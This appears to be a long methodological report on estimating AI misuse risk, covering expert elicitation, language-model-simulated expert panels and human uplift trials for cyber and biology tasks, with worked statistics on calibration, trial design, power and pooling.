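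A range of 0.20 to 0.60 means that the expert is unsure of the average success rate across all the attempts in the scenario. Readers can easily misread it as saying that weak attackers succeed 20 per cent of the time and strong ones 60 per cent.

When asked for a best guess, experts tend to report the most likely value, which can be far from the average when the uncertainty is lopsided. For example, if the number of attempts per year is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 45, the formula SaferAI uses for such quantities gives an average of (5 + 4 × 10 + 45) / 6, or 15. An analyst who put the best guess of 10 into the risk equation would understate the expected harm by a third.

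To estimate uplift, the organisers tie each question to a *risk indicator*, a measurement from which experts infer a stage probability. In SaferAI's work, the indicator is the hardest task on a benchmark that a hypothetical AI model can solve. Murray and colleagues define this as a task that the model solves more than 90% of the time, where it also solves all easier tasks that reliably and usually fails harder ones. Experts repeat their estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They are free to infer what else such a model could do, and much of the disagreement described below comes from that inference.

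### Weighting experts by known answers

SaferAI's version of IDEA weights all experts equally. Roger Cooke proposed an alternative, the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In this model, each expert answers the real questions along with *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst already knows. The analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions.

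For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below each. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, then out of 20 true answers about one should fall below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. Counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 fit this pattern closely. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 4 and 6 has given ranges that are much too narrow, since 11 of the 20 answers lie outside them.

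Cooke turns the comparison into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a realistic expert would miss the pattern by at least this much by chance. The score is about 0.97 for the first expert and about 1 in 70,000 for the other. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so narrow ranges add much weight only if the expert is also accurate.

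Murray and colleagues don't test their experts in this way. They provide simple calibration exercises as training, but they report no scores on known-answer questions and weight everyone equally. Equal weighting may do little harm. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method with 22 experts in a 2019 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and Lorenz and Fritz found that the weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equal-weight median. The bigger problem is that, without known-answer questions, readers have no evidence of whether the experts' ranges are too narrow.

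Good seed questions for AI misuse would be hard to write, but possible. An organiser might ask experts to estimate an incident rate that a security firm has measured but not published, or the result of a finished but unpublished trial. Experts who do well on these questions might not be good at judging attackers who use a future AI model, but the questions would at least reveal any expert whose ranges almost never contain the true value.

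### The 2025 pilot

The first attempt to connect a benchmark to a stage probability was small and covered a single stage from a model of cybercrime against large companies. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looked at the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware, given success at the earlier stages and full access to an AI model. The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

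The experts estimated the attacker's probability of success, assuming that a given puzzle was the hardest the AI model could solve. The baseline was 25 per cent, which professional forecasters had estimated for a separate study. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their answers.

The organisers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left halfway through, leaving seven complete sets of responses. The organisers excluded two of these because the experts had misunderstood the question. The pooled estimates rose from the 25 per cent baseline to between 30 and 35 per cent with the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to between 40 and 65 per cent for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

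"The whole benchmark" is a slight overstatement, because four of Cybench's 40 puzzles had taken human teams longer than the hardest one the experts saw. The top range is also wide partly because the organisers had divided the experts into two groups, which disagreed. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought puzzles were a poor guide to real malware development, which involves many connected problems at once, and doubted that criminals would use the model well.

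In the published answers for the second puzzle, discussion barely narrowed this gap. The groups' averages were 43 and 27 per cent before it and about 42 and 28 per cent afterwards. Discussion did bring estimates closer together within each group, and it can correct plain misreadings. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75 to 30 per cent between rounds. But on the third puzzle, only five people's estimates remain, three from one group and two from the other, so the pooled average depends heavily on who attended the workshop.

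Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new puzzle simply because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. This tendency would produce a rising curve even if the experts saw no real increase in risk. Presenting the puzzles in random order would help separate the two effects, though experts would still know which were harder.

AI models have improved a lot since then. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55 to 60 per cent by October 2025. OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical" for its cyber capability, which suggests that a model as capable as the strongest one the pilot asked about now exists. The 30–35 per cent estimate therefore no longer describes current models. The higher estimate may be out of date too, because the indicator can't distinguish between models that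 solve every puzzle, so the estimate stays at 40 to 65 per cent however capable they become.

### The nine-expert study

The pilot covered one stage in two hours. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, SaferAI elicited estimates for a complete risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated ten factors, including stage probabilities, the number of attackers and the harm per attack, each at five levels of AI capability. Each expert had to give four numbers for each of the 50 combinations, or 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. The work took weeks or months, and SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios.

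SaferAI had no known answers to check the experts' estimates against, so it compared their uncertainty with their disagreement. If an expert's best guess is far from the group average, it is reasonable to give a wider range, since many informed colleagues disagree. SaferAI calls the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average "coherence to consensus". A score near 1 means that an expert's ranges widen as their best guesses move away from the group average, and a score near 0 means that they don't. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

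This is a much weaker test than Cooke's, because all nine experts can score well while making the same mistake, and a lone expert who is right and justifiably confident scores badly. But the low scores show that some experts' ranges are a poor guide to how far their estimates are from their colleagues', which is a reason not to read a narrow range as a sign of knowledge.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the disagreement grew for quantities but not for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no ceiling. The difference matters because the risk equation multiplies the factors. If two experts otherwise agree, stage probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 make their totals differ by a third, while estimates of 20 and 100 attackers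 make them differ fivefold.

A few answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI help made attackers much worse off. This could happen if the model misled them, but attackers could also stop using it, and SaferAI suspects that the expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every capability level. This expert may have judged that AI doesn't matter for that factor, or may have been tired after dozens of similar questions.

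Some disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Participants in the pilot asked how strong the victim's defences were, how much time the attackers had, and whether the AI could solve a puzzle once or every time. SaferAI later settled the last point by defining it as nine times in ten. But in an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, someone replying on behalf of the modellers conceded that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. They argued for narrow questions because, with broader ones, experts would picture very different scenarios without anyone noticing.

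### A check with planted errors

The uplift estimates start from baseline values that SaferAI's team drafts and an outside expert reviews. Reviewers may be swayed by the numbers in a finished model, so Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, from 50 to 85 per cent, from 70 to 90 per cent and from 90 to 25 per cent, and rewrote the supporting reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three changes.

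The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Unlike in a normal review, the team had warned the reviewer that the model might contain falsified values, and two of the three changes were large. His objections to the two inflated values were also mild. He called the first "probably a little high" and suggested 60 per cent, between the original 50 and the false 85, as one would expect if the false value had partly swayed him.

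Murray and colleagues print the reviewer's comments on only the three false values. A reviewer who also objected to most of the nine genuine values would have caught all three without being able to tell good estimates from bad. The test concerned baselines, so it provides no evidence about how well experts judge uplift.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are too slow and expensive for risk models with thousands of parameters, so SaferAI also used a language model to simulate experts. SaferAI wrote five expert profiles, such as a professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each expert. The prompts had Claude analyse what a benchmark task reveals about an AI model's abilities, then give a probability and a range, and critique the answer. A second round of estimates did not improve the results, so SaferAI used only one round.

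SaferAI compared the simulated experts with the nine human experts on the ransomware model. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of each other on average and never more than 15 per cent apart. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The estimated increase in total risk was much higher with the human experts' numbers, in places more than ten times as high.

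Totals can diverge widely even when most of the individual estimates agree, because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts were 50 per cent lower on each of three quantities (attackers, attempts and harm per success), their total would be an eighth of the human one. At 70 per cent lower on each, it would be about one thirty-seventh. A 6 per cent shortfall on each of seven stage probabilities would cut the total by only about a third. A few very high estimates also raise the human average considerably, since it lies above the middle half of the results.

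For some factors, the simulated experts estimated less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, even though the question stipulates that the first model can do everything the second can. An attacker should therefore never be worse off with it. SaferAI suggests that the estimates may depend on how relevant a task looks to the stage rather than on how hard it is. The simulated answers also vary less than those of human experts, and their uncertainty does not grow steadily with model capability, as the human experts' does.

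Narrow ranges can even make an uplift look like a reduction in risk. For example, the number of yearly attempts from earlier was most likely 10 but possibly as high as 45, with an average of 15. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 11 but gives a range of only 8 to 14, the average falls to 11, and the model shows AI reducing the number of attempts by more than a quarter. SaferAI thinks this effect partly explains why current AI seemed to lower the total risk in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had also predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

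Simulated experts supplied the uplift estimates for eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, and one human expert then checked them for implausible values. SaferAI regards the results as illustrative and advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

### "Scalable Delphi"

Lorenz and Fritz, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested the idea more thoroughly in a paper first released in February 2026. The figures here come from a later revision. Language models fill every role in their procedure. Five simulated experts with different profiles answer separately, another instance acts as facilitator and writes an anonymous summary of their arguments, and the five then revise their answers.

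They first tested the simulated panel on questions with known answers, similar to Cooke's seed questions. Nobody knows the true value of a stage probability, so they used the success rates of AI agents on three security benchmarks instead. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the remaining results. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and for a baseline that guesses the average of the other results.

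| Benchmark | AI agents tested | Correlation with true rates | Panel's error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

Next they removed information to see what the predictions relied on. With the names of the agents and benchmarks hidden, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The correlation can be negative because hiding a strong agent's result lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near the average will guess low for strong agents and high for weak ones. Telling the panel which AI agents it was judging restored most of the accuracy, whereas a description of the benchmark alone hardly helped.

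The panels therefore relied largely on what the language models had learned about particular AI systems. That knowledge is useful for ranking AI agents on a benchmark, but judging how often criminals succeed with an agent's help is a different task, for which nobody can give the panel results from nineteen similar attackers.

The experiment also tested the calibration of the simulated experts, which had never been done for the human ones. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz caution against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. The point estimates were good, but an analyst who fed the ranges into a risk model could understate the uncertainty.

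Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the two SaferAI elicitations with panels simulated by language models. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the more worried group's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher. On the ransomware model, the simulated panels' probabilities were again close to the humans', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attempts were not.

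One disagreement came from a misreading. The briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. When asked about the payment, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, so their estimates fell below the baseline. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. The same mistake might explain why the human expert's answer was about three times lower than the baseline, though this is a guess. Organisers can test such explanations by rerunning a simulated panel in an afternoon, which is rarely possible with a panel of nine specialists.

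However, five profiles are a poor substitute for five people. On the ransomware questions, different profiles running on the same language model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the facilitator's summary. The same profile running on different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterward. A panel's apparent agreement therefore reflects the choice of language model more than the strength of the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models, rather than by the final range.

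### Agreement and accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz treat a simulated panel's agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence that its judgments are right. They treat success on checkable questions and sensitivity to evidence as necessary conditions. They also note that experts can be wrong, so disagreement doesn't automatically count against the panel.

Agreement between the expert panel and the language-model panel is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Nobody has scored the experts' estimates against real outcomes, so a match shows only that a language model can reproduce expert opinion. The panels also aren't independent. Language models are trained on the same reports and papers that the experts read and write, and both panels work from the same briefing with the same baseline. If that baseline is too low, both panels will probably start too low and still agree.

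It is also unclear which experts a simulated panel should match. The human groups in the pilot were so far apart that a simulated panel could hardly differ much from both. GPT-5.1's forecasts were close to those of the more worried group, which counts in its favour only if that group was right, and the pilot does not show whether it was. Agreement was closest near the known baseline, where staying near the starting figure works well. It was weakest for much more capable AI models and for open-ended counts, and forecasts of catastrophic misuse depend mostly on such cases.

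Lorenz and Fritz made sure the language models could not have memorised the answers, since both SaferAI studies came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended. The models and the experts could still make the same errors.

A simulated panel may be better used to critique the human one. Even if its estimates are wrong, it can show which questions are ambiguous, which assumptions change the answer, and where different language models give different estimates. Murray and colleagues propose testing the estimates by registering predictions before an experiment on AI help in cyberattacks, then comparing them with the result. If human and simulated experts both made such predictions, the experiment would supply the known answers that Cooke's method needs.

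## Uplift trials on parts of a pathway

In an *uplift trial*, researchers compare people who do a task with AI help and people who do it without. This gives a measured success rate instead of an opinion about what the rate would be. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt a real attack, so they often use a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for a stage they can't test directly. Estimating the probability of success at that stage from a trial therefore requires judging how closely the proxy resembles the stage and whether enough people took part to support a conclusion.

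### How researchers set up a trial

The largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 sessions of four hours each. Together, the tasks model a workflow that biologists use in ordinary research and an attacker could misuse. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

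If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might all choose the chatbot group, and researchers couldn't tell whether motivation or AI help explained their success. Random assignment makes the groups differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

The resources available to the control group set the trial's baseline. Hong and colleagues let the control group use search engines, scientific databases and videos, and read online forums but not post on them. They blocked chatbots and the AI-written summaries that search engines display. Both groups took a four-hour course on using chatbots before the assignment, so the course can't explain a difference between them.

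Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. The result therefore applies to beginners under those limits. AI might help an expert, or a beginner with a year to work, more or less than it helped these participants.

For each task, the researchers set a pass mark and an easier milestone. Two coordinators who played no part in the analysis collected and shuffled the two groups' samples, so the staff who tested them didn't know who had used a chatbot. Otherwise, graders might have treated one group more strictly without noticing. The pass marks were a matter of judgment, and the researchers lowered one after the trial, before they knew who was in which group, to match what their own staff could achieve. Before the trial began, they had registered the main outcome as passing all three tasks they regarded as the core of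 the workflow.

### Fresh starts and gates

Researchers also decide who may attempt each task. In a fresh-start design, every participant attempts every task, while in a gated design, only people who passed the previous task go on. A stage probability is the chance of success among people who passed the earlier stages, but a fresh-start design measures success among all participants, including any who failed an earlier task.

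Suppose 200 of 1,000 attackers are skilled and 800 are unskilled. Skilled attackers pass stage A 80 per cent of the time and stage B 70 per cent of the time. Unskilled attackers pass each stage 10 per cent of the time. AI help raises the unskilled attackers' chance of passing stage A to 50 per cent and changes nothing else.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
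| Pass stage A without AI | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Then pass stage B without AI | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Pass stage A with AI | 160 | 400 | 560 |
| Then pass stage B with AI | 112 | 40 | 152 |

A fresh-start trial of stage B would test all 1,000 people, and 220 would pass, a rate of 0.22. The stage probability is higher, at 120 out of 240, or 0.5, because most of the people who reach stage B are skilled. An analyst who multiplied the two fresh-start rates would estimate the pathway probability as 0.24 × 0.22, or 0.053, less than half the true 0.12. The analyst would also overstate the uplift. In the fresh-start trials, AI would multiply the pass rate by 2.3 at stage A and leave it unchanged at stage B, which implies an overall ratio of 2.3. But the pathway probability rises only from 0.12 to 0.152, a ratio of 1.27, because most of the additional people who pass stage A fail at stage B.

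A gated trial gives the right factors for the chain rule, which are 0.5 without AI and 0.27 (152 out of 560) with it. But someone who saw only these figures might conclude that AI nearly halves the chance of passing stage B, although it changes nobody's chance there. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start of the trial, but they differ by the time they reach the gate. So a fresh-start trial can show whether AI helps a fixed group of people with a task, and a gated trial can supply the stage probability, but neither can do both.

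Hong and colleagues mixed the two designs. Participants could work on most tasks in parallel, but one core task was open only to people who had succeeded at another. The published success rates are calculated over everyone in the group, including people who never qualified for the restricted task. That task's rate therefore already reflects failures at the earlier one, and multiplying the two rates would count those failures twice. In the example, 12 per cent of all attackers pass stage B, and multiplying this by the 24 per cent who pass stage A gives 2.9 per cent, about a quarter of the true 12 per cent.

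Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate for safety, so no participant had to start a task with a flawed product from the previous one. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI help on a single task from the effects of the task's difficulty, timing and prerequisites, and of participants' choice of what to attempt.

### Trials that grade written plans

Early trials tested people's written work rather than their practical skills. OpenAI's early-warning study of January 2024 scored written answers for each stage. In the same month, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 teams were randomly assigned to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), and that the models it tested dated from the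 summer of 2023. With 15 teams split almost evenly, a study would usually detect only differences of at least about one and a half times the typical spread between teams, so the result couldn't rule out a moderate benefit.

Anthropic has run several trials of this kind. It says the control group has only the internet because that is the alternative most people can easily reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the trials. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps. The institute listed no human uplift trials for the six other companies it assessed, although OpenAI and Meta had published human trials in 2024.

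When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the control group scored 25 per cent and that people using the model scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63 per cent. It treated a fivefold gain as the sign of significant risk. If the highest possible score is 100 per cent, no model could have produced that gain, because a baseline of 25 per cent caps the ratio at 4.

A rubric score doesn't measure the chance of success, either. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two more human trials, including one on virology protocols. Average scores in that trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for participants using an agentic version of the model, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6.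 If a single critical failure ruins a protocol, as the name suggests, almost nobody may have succeeded even in a group that averaged 0.68.

Converting an average number of failures into the probability that a protocol has none requires an assumption about how failures are distributed across protocols. If they occurred independently, about 1.4 per cent of protocols would have no failures at an average of 4.3, and about 0.14 per cent at an average of 6.6, so a difference of 2.3 failures would mean a tenfold uplift. If failures cluster in the weakest participants' protocols, both percentages would be higher and the ratio could be quite different.

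Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 novices across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The organisers fixed the same opening choices for every participant. Experts who didn't know which plans had AI help scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. At least two technical and two operational experts read every plan, and another expert joined when their estimates of the likelihood of success differed by 30 percentage points or more.

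The study counted AI help as material if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. One of the four domains met this criterion. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer met it when retested.

Requiring a rise of at least a tenth of the scale favours stages that are already fairly easy. On a 0–100 scale for the likelihood of success, a rise from 60 to 70 per cent qualifies but multiplies the pathway probability by only 1.17, while a rise from 2 to 8 per cent does not qualify even though it quadruples that probability.

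In a trial that grades plans, nobody carries them out, so the likelihood of success at each stage is still an expert's opinion. That opinion is better grounded than the estimates in the previous section, because the expert is judging a real person's plan without knowing how the person produced it. The trial improves the evidence on what people would try, but it can't show whether the plans would work.

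### Trials on a computer

Researchers can check the answers to computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it. The abstract's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, but the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.

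Many of the trial's answers come from the same few people. Ten participants without a science background did all the short-answer tasks over two months, switching between working with and without AI. Comparing each person's results with and without AI cancels out differences in ability, but the order of switching was fixed rather than random. The trial's evidence on how short-answer results vary between novices is limited to these ten people. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds, and most did a single longer task in one condition.

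On the only benchmark where AI help didn't raise scores, the organisers had given every participant the published paper describing the method the task depends on. The control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the step where a chatbot would have helped most, which was finding the paper. A trial of a single stage can hide uplift in the same way if it gives participants a perfect starting point. The evidence from this benchmark is weak, however, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

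On most benchmarks, the best AI model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI. A trial's results depend on both the model's abilities and the participants' skill at using it, so they may understate how much the model would help a more practised user.

Cyber trials can be gated more naturally, because each phase of a simulated attack depends on the one before. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recorded which phases of hacking challenges 62 of its employees completed and how long each phase took. Of 141 volunteers, these 62 remained after eligibility checks, scheduling and dropouts. The researchers classed half as security experts and half as novices, based on self-reported experience.

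*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI tools and asked all of them to complete three simulated attacks. The differences in completion were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Novices who finished an attack did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant.

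Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to carry on, rather than an equal boost throughout. A trial that started new participants at a later stage would miss this effect, because they wouldn't have just had an early success and some might give up sooner.

The trials also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic removed its safeguards for the planning trial, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. In the RAND cyber trial, the models refused requests from half of the people with AI. An analyst can apply the access probability from the first section to the results of trials without safeguards, but applying it to the RAND result would count the refusals twice.

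### How many people a trial needs

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 participants with chatbots passed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few participants passed that the results are weak evidence about any difference between the groups.

The *power* of a trial is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. For pass rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

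n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. Telling a pass rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. In each row below, AI help doubles the chance of success.

| Without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
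|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 |

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, which require about 75 people per group. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The researchers later calculated that, because the actual rates were so low, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

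Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true success rates were 5 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it, a trial with 75 people per group would reach significance only if about 15 per cent of the AI users succeeded, against 5 per cent of the control group. Anyone who read only the significant results would believe that AI help triples the success rate, when it actually doubles it.

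A gated design needs far more people than a fresh-start one. In the four-stage example from the first section, AI help raised the success rate at the last stage from 0.5 to 0.55. Detecting that difference takes about 1,560 people per group at that stage. Only 40 in 1,000 unaided attempts get that far, so the control group would have to start with about 39,000 people. No laboratory could run a trial that large, and even a fresh-start version would need about twenty times as many people as the trial Hong and colleagues ran.

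Researchers need fewer participants if they score people's work instead of recording only success or failure. If scores typically vary by about 20 points between people, a trial with 63 people per group can detect a gain of 10 points, and one with seven per group can detect a gain of 30. This is why Anthropic can learn something from groups of eight to ten. But, as described above, the analyst still has to work out what a gain of 30 points means for the chance of success.

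Measuring many things at once also makes false alarms more likely. Four separate tests at the 5 per cent level have up to a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this because they regarded each task as a separate skill. Gupta and colleagues did, which makes false alarms rarer but real effects harder to detect.

### From a trial result to a stage probability

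Suppose that in a trial with 75 people per group, 15 (20 per cent) pass the stage without AI and 24 (32 per cent) pass with it. The attackers in the risk model may start from a different baseline, so the analyst shouldn't just enter 0.32. If past incidents suggest that these attackers pass 40 per cent of the time without AI, the analyst can apply the trial's odds ratio of 1.88 to that baseline, which gives a probability of about 0.56 with AI.

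The trial's 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.9 to 4.0, so the stage probability could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.73. That range covers only chance variation in who took part. The real stage may also respond to AI help differently from the proxy task. If the analyst thinks the real odds ratio could plausibly be half or double the trial's, the range widens to 0.31–0.78. Whether the trial had 75 people per group or 60 hardly affects the width, because so much of the uncertainty comes from the proxy.

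The trial doesn't show how large that allowance should be. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the tasks. If these changes removed obstacles that a chatbot can't help with, the trial's success rates are too high. If a chatbot would have helped with the omitted work, the trial missed some uplift. Experts can judge which is more likely for a particular stage, so elicitation is still useful when a trial is available, but for a narrower question.

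Trial volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Zhang and colleagues paid their short-answer participants an hourly wage with no bonus for success. The researchers cite this as a reason not to cheat, but it also gave participants little reason to try very hard. Someone determined to cause harm might study at night, seek out better tools and persist for months. Such a person would probably do better both with and without AI, so the uplift might not be larger.

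The laboratory trial provides some evidence on this point. When Hong and colleagues looked only at people who had kept to the full schedule, the success rate on one core task rose from 55 to 63 per cent in the control group and from 69 to 80 per cent in the AI group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28. However, people who attend every session of a paid study are still very different from people who want to cause harm, and excluding the other participants loses some of the protection of random assignment.

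The models in a trial are usually out of date by the time anyone reads the results. Hong and colleagues' participants began with the chatbots of June 2025 and received GPT-5 on day 28, and the paper appeared the following February. The RAND cyber trial went out of date even faster. A month after its publication, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents available in April had solved each of the trial's challenges in under an hour. Attackers can now get better AI help than the RAND trial tested.

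The control group's results stay valid longer than the AI group's, because the internet without AI changes more slowly than the models do. Analysts can therefore keep the measured baseline and ask experts to update the uplift, guided by benchmark scores. Trials with novices may also stop being the most useful kind. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, so the open question for the company is whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. In September 2026, an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encouraged the company to scale up the evaluations that people carry out.

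### One model for several stages

When no single task has enough successes, researchers can analyse all of them together. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

log-odds that person i passes task j = ease of task j + skill of person i + AI effect on task j

The last term applies only to people with chatbots. The model treats the AI effects on the five tasks as related, so each task's estimate also uses data from the others. This method, called partial pooling, pulls more uncertain estimates further towards the average.

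Suppose the average ratio across stages is 1.4, and one stage shows a ratio of 2.5 in a small trial. With plausible values for the uncertainty, pooling might reduce that estimate to about 1.6. If the same 2.5 came from a much larger trial, pooling might reduce it only to 2.1. Pooling improves the estimate if the 2.5 was mostly luck, but makes it worse if AI really does make an unusual difference at that stage. Five tasks provide little evidence about how often such exceptions occur.

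The laboratory model's best estimate is that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the ratio is above 1. Hong and colleagues conclude that an effect larger than 2.62 is unlikely. That upper bound is perhaps the trial's most useful result for a risk model, but it holds only for beginners using the chatbots of mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than one registered in advance.

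A ratio for a typical task is not a stage probability, and it can't simply be multiplied along a chain. Cubing 1.42 would suggest that chatbots nearly triple the chance of passing three tasks, but the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason for the gap is that participants who pass all three tend to be skilled and have less to gain, like the skilled attackers in the earlier example.

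### No effect on the whole, small gains on the parts

For the whole sequence of core tasks, the chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both a doubling of the chance of success and a cut of three-quarters, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that chatbots had no effect.

The result leaves the uplift unknown but is much more informative about the absolute success rate. With 4 successes in 77, the true success rate of such beginners with chatbots is probably below about 13 per cent, far below the 27 per cent the forecasters expected and the 40 per cent the researchers had planned for. A risk model that used either of those higher figures for this population and these tools would need correcting.

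Results for individual parts of the workflow more consistently suggest some benefit. Success rates were higher with chatbots on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the chatbot group had got that far. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage can show up at many steps. Their analysis allows for this and puts the probability of a positive effect between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

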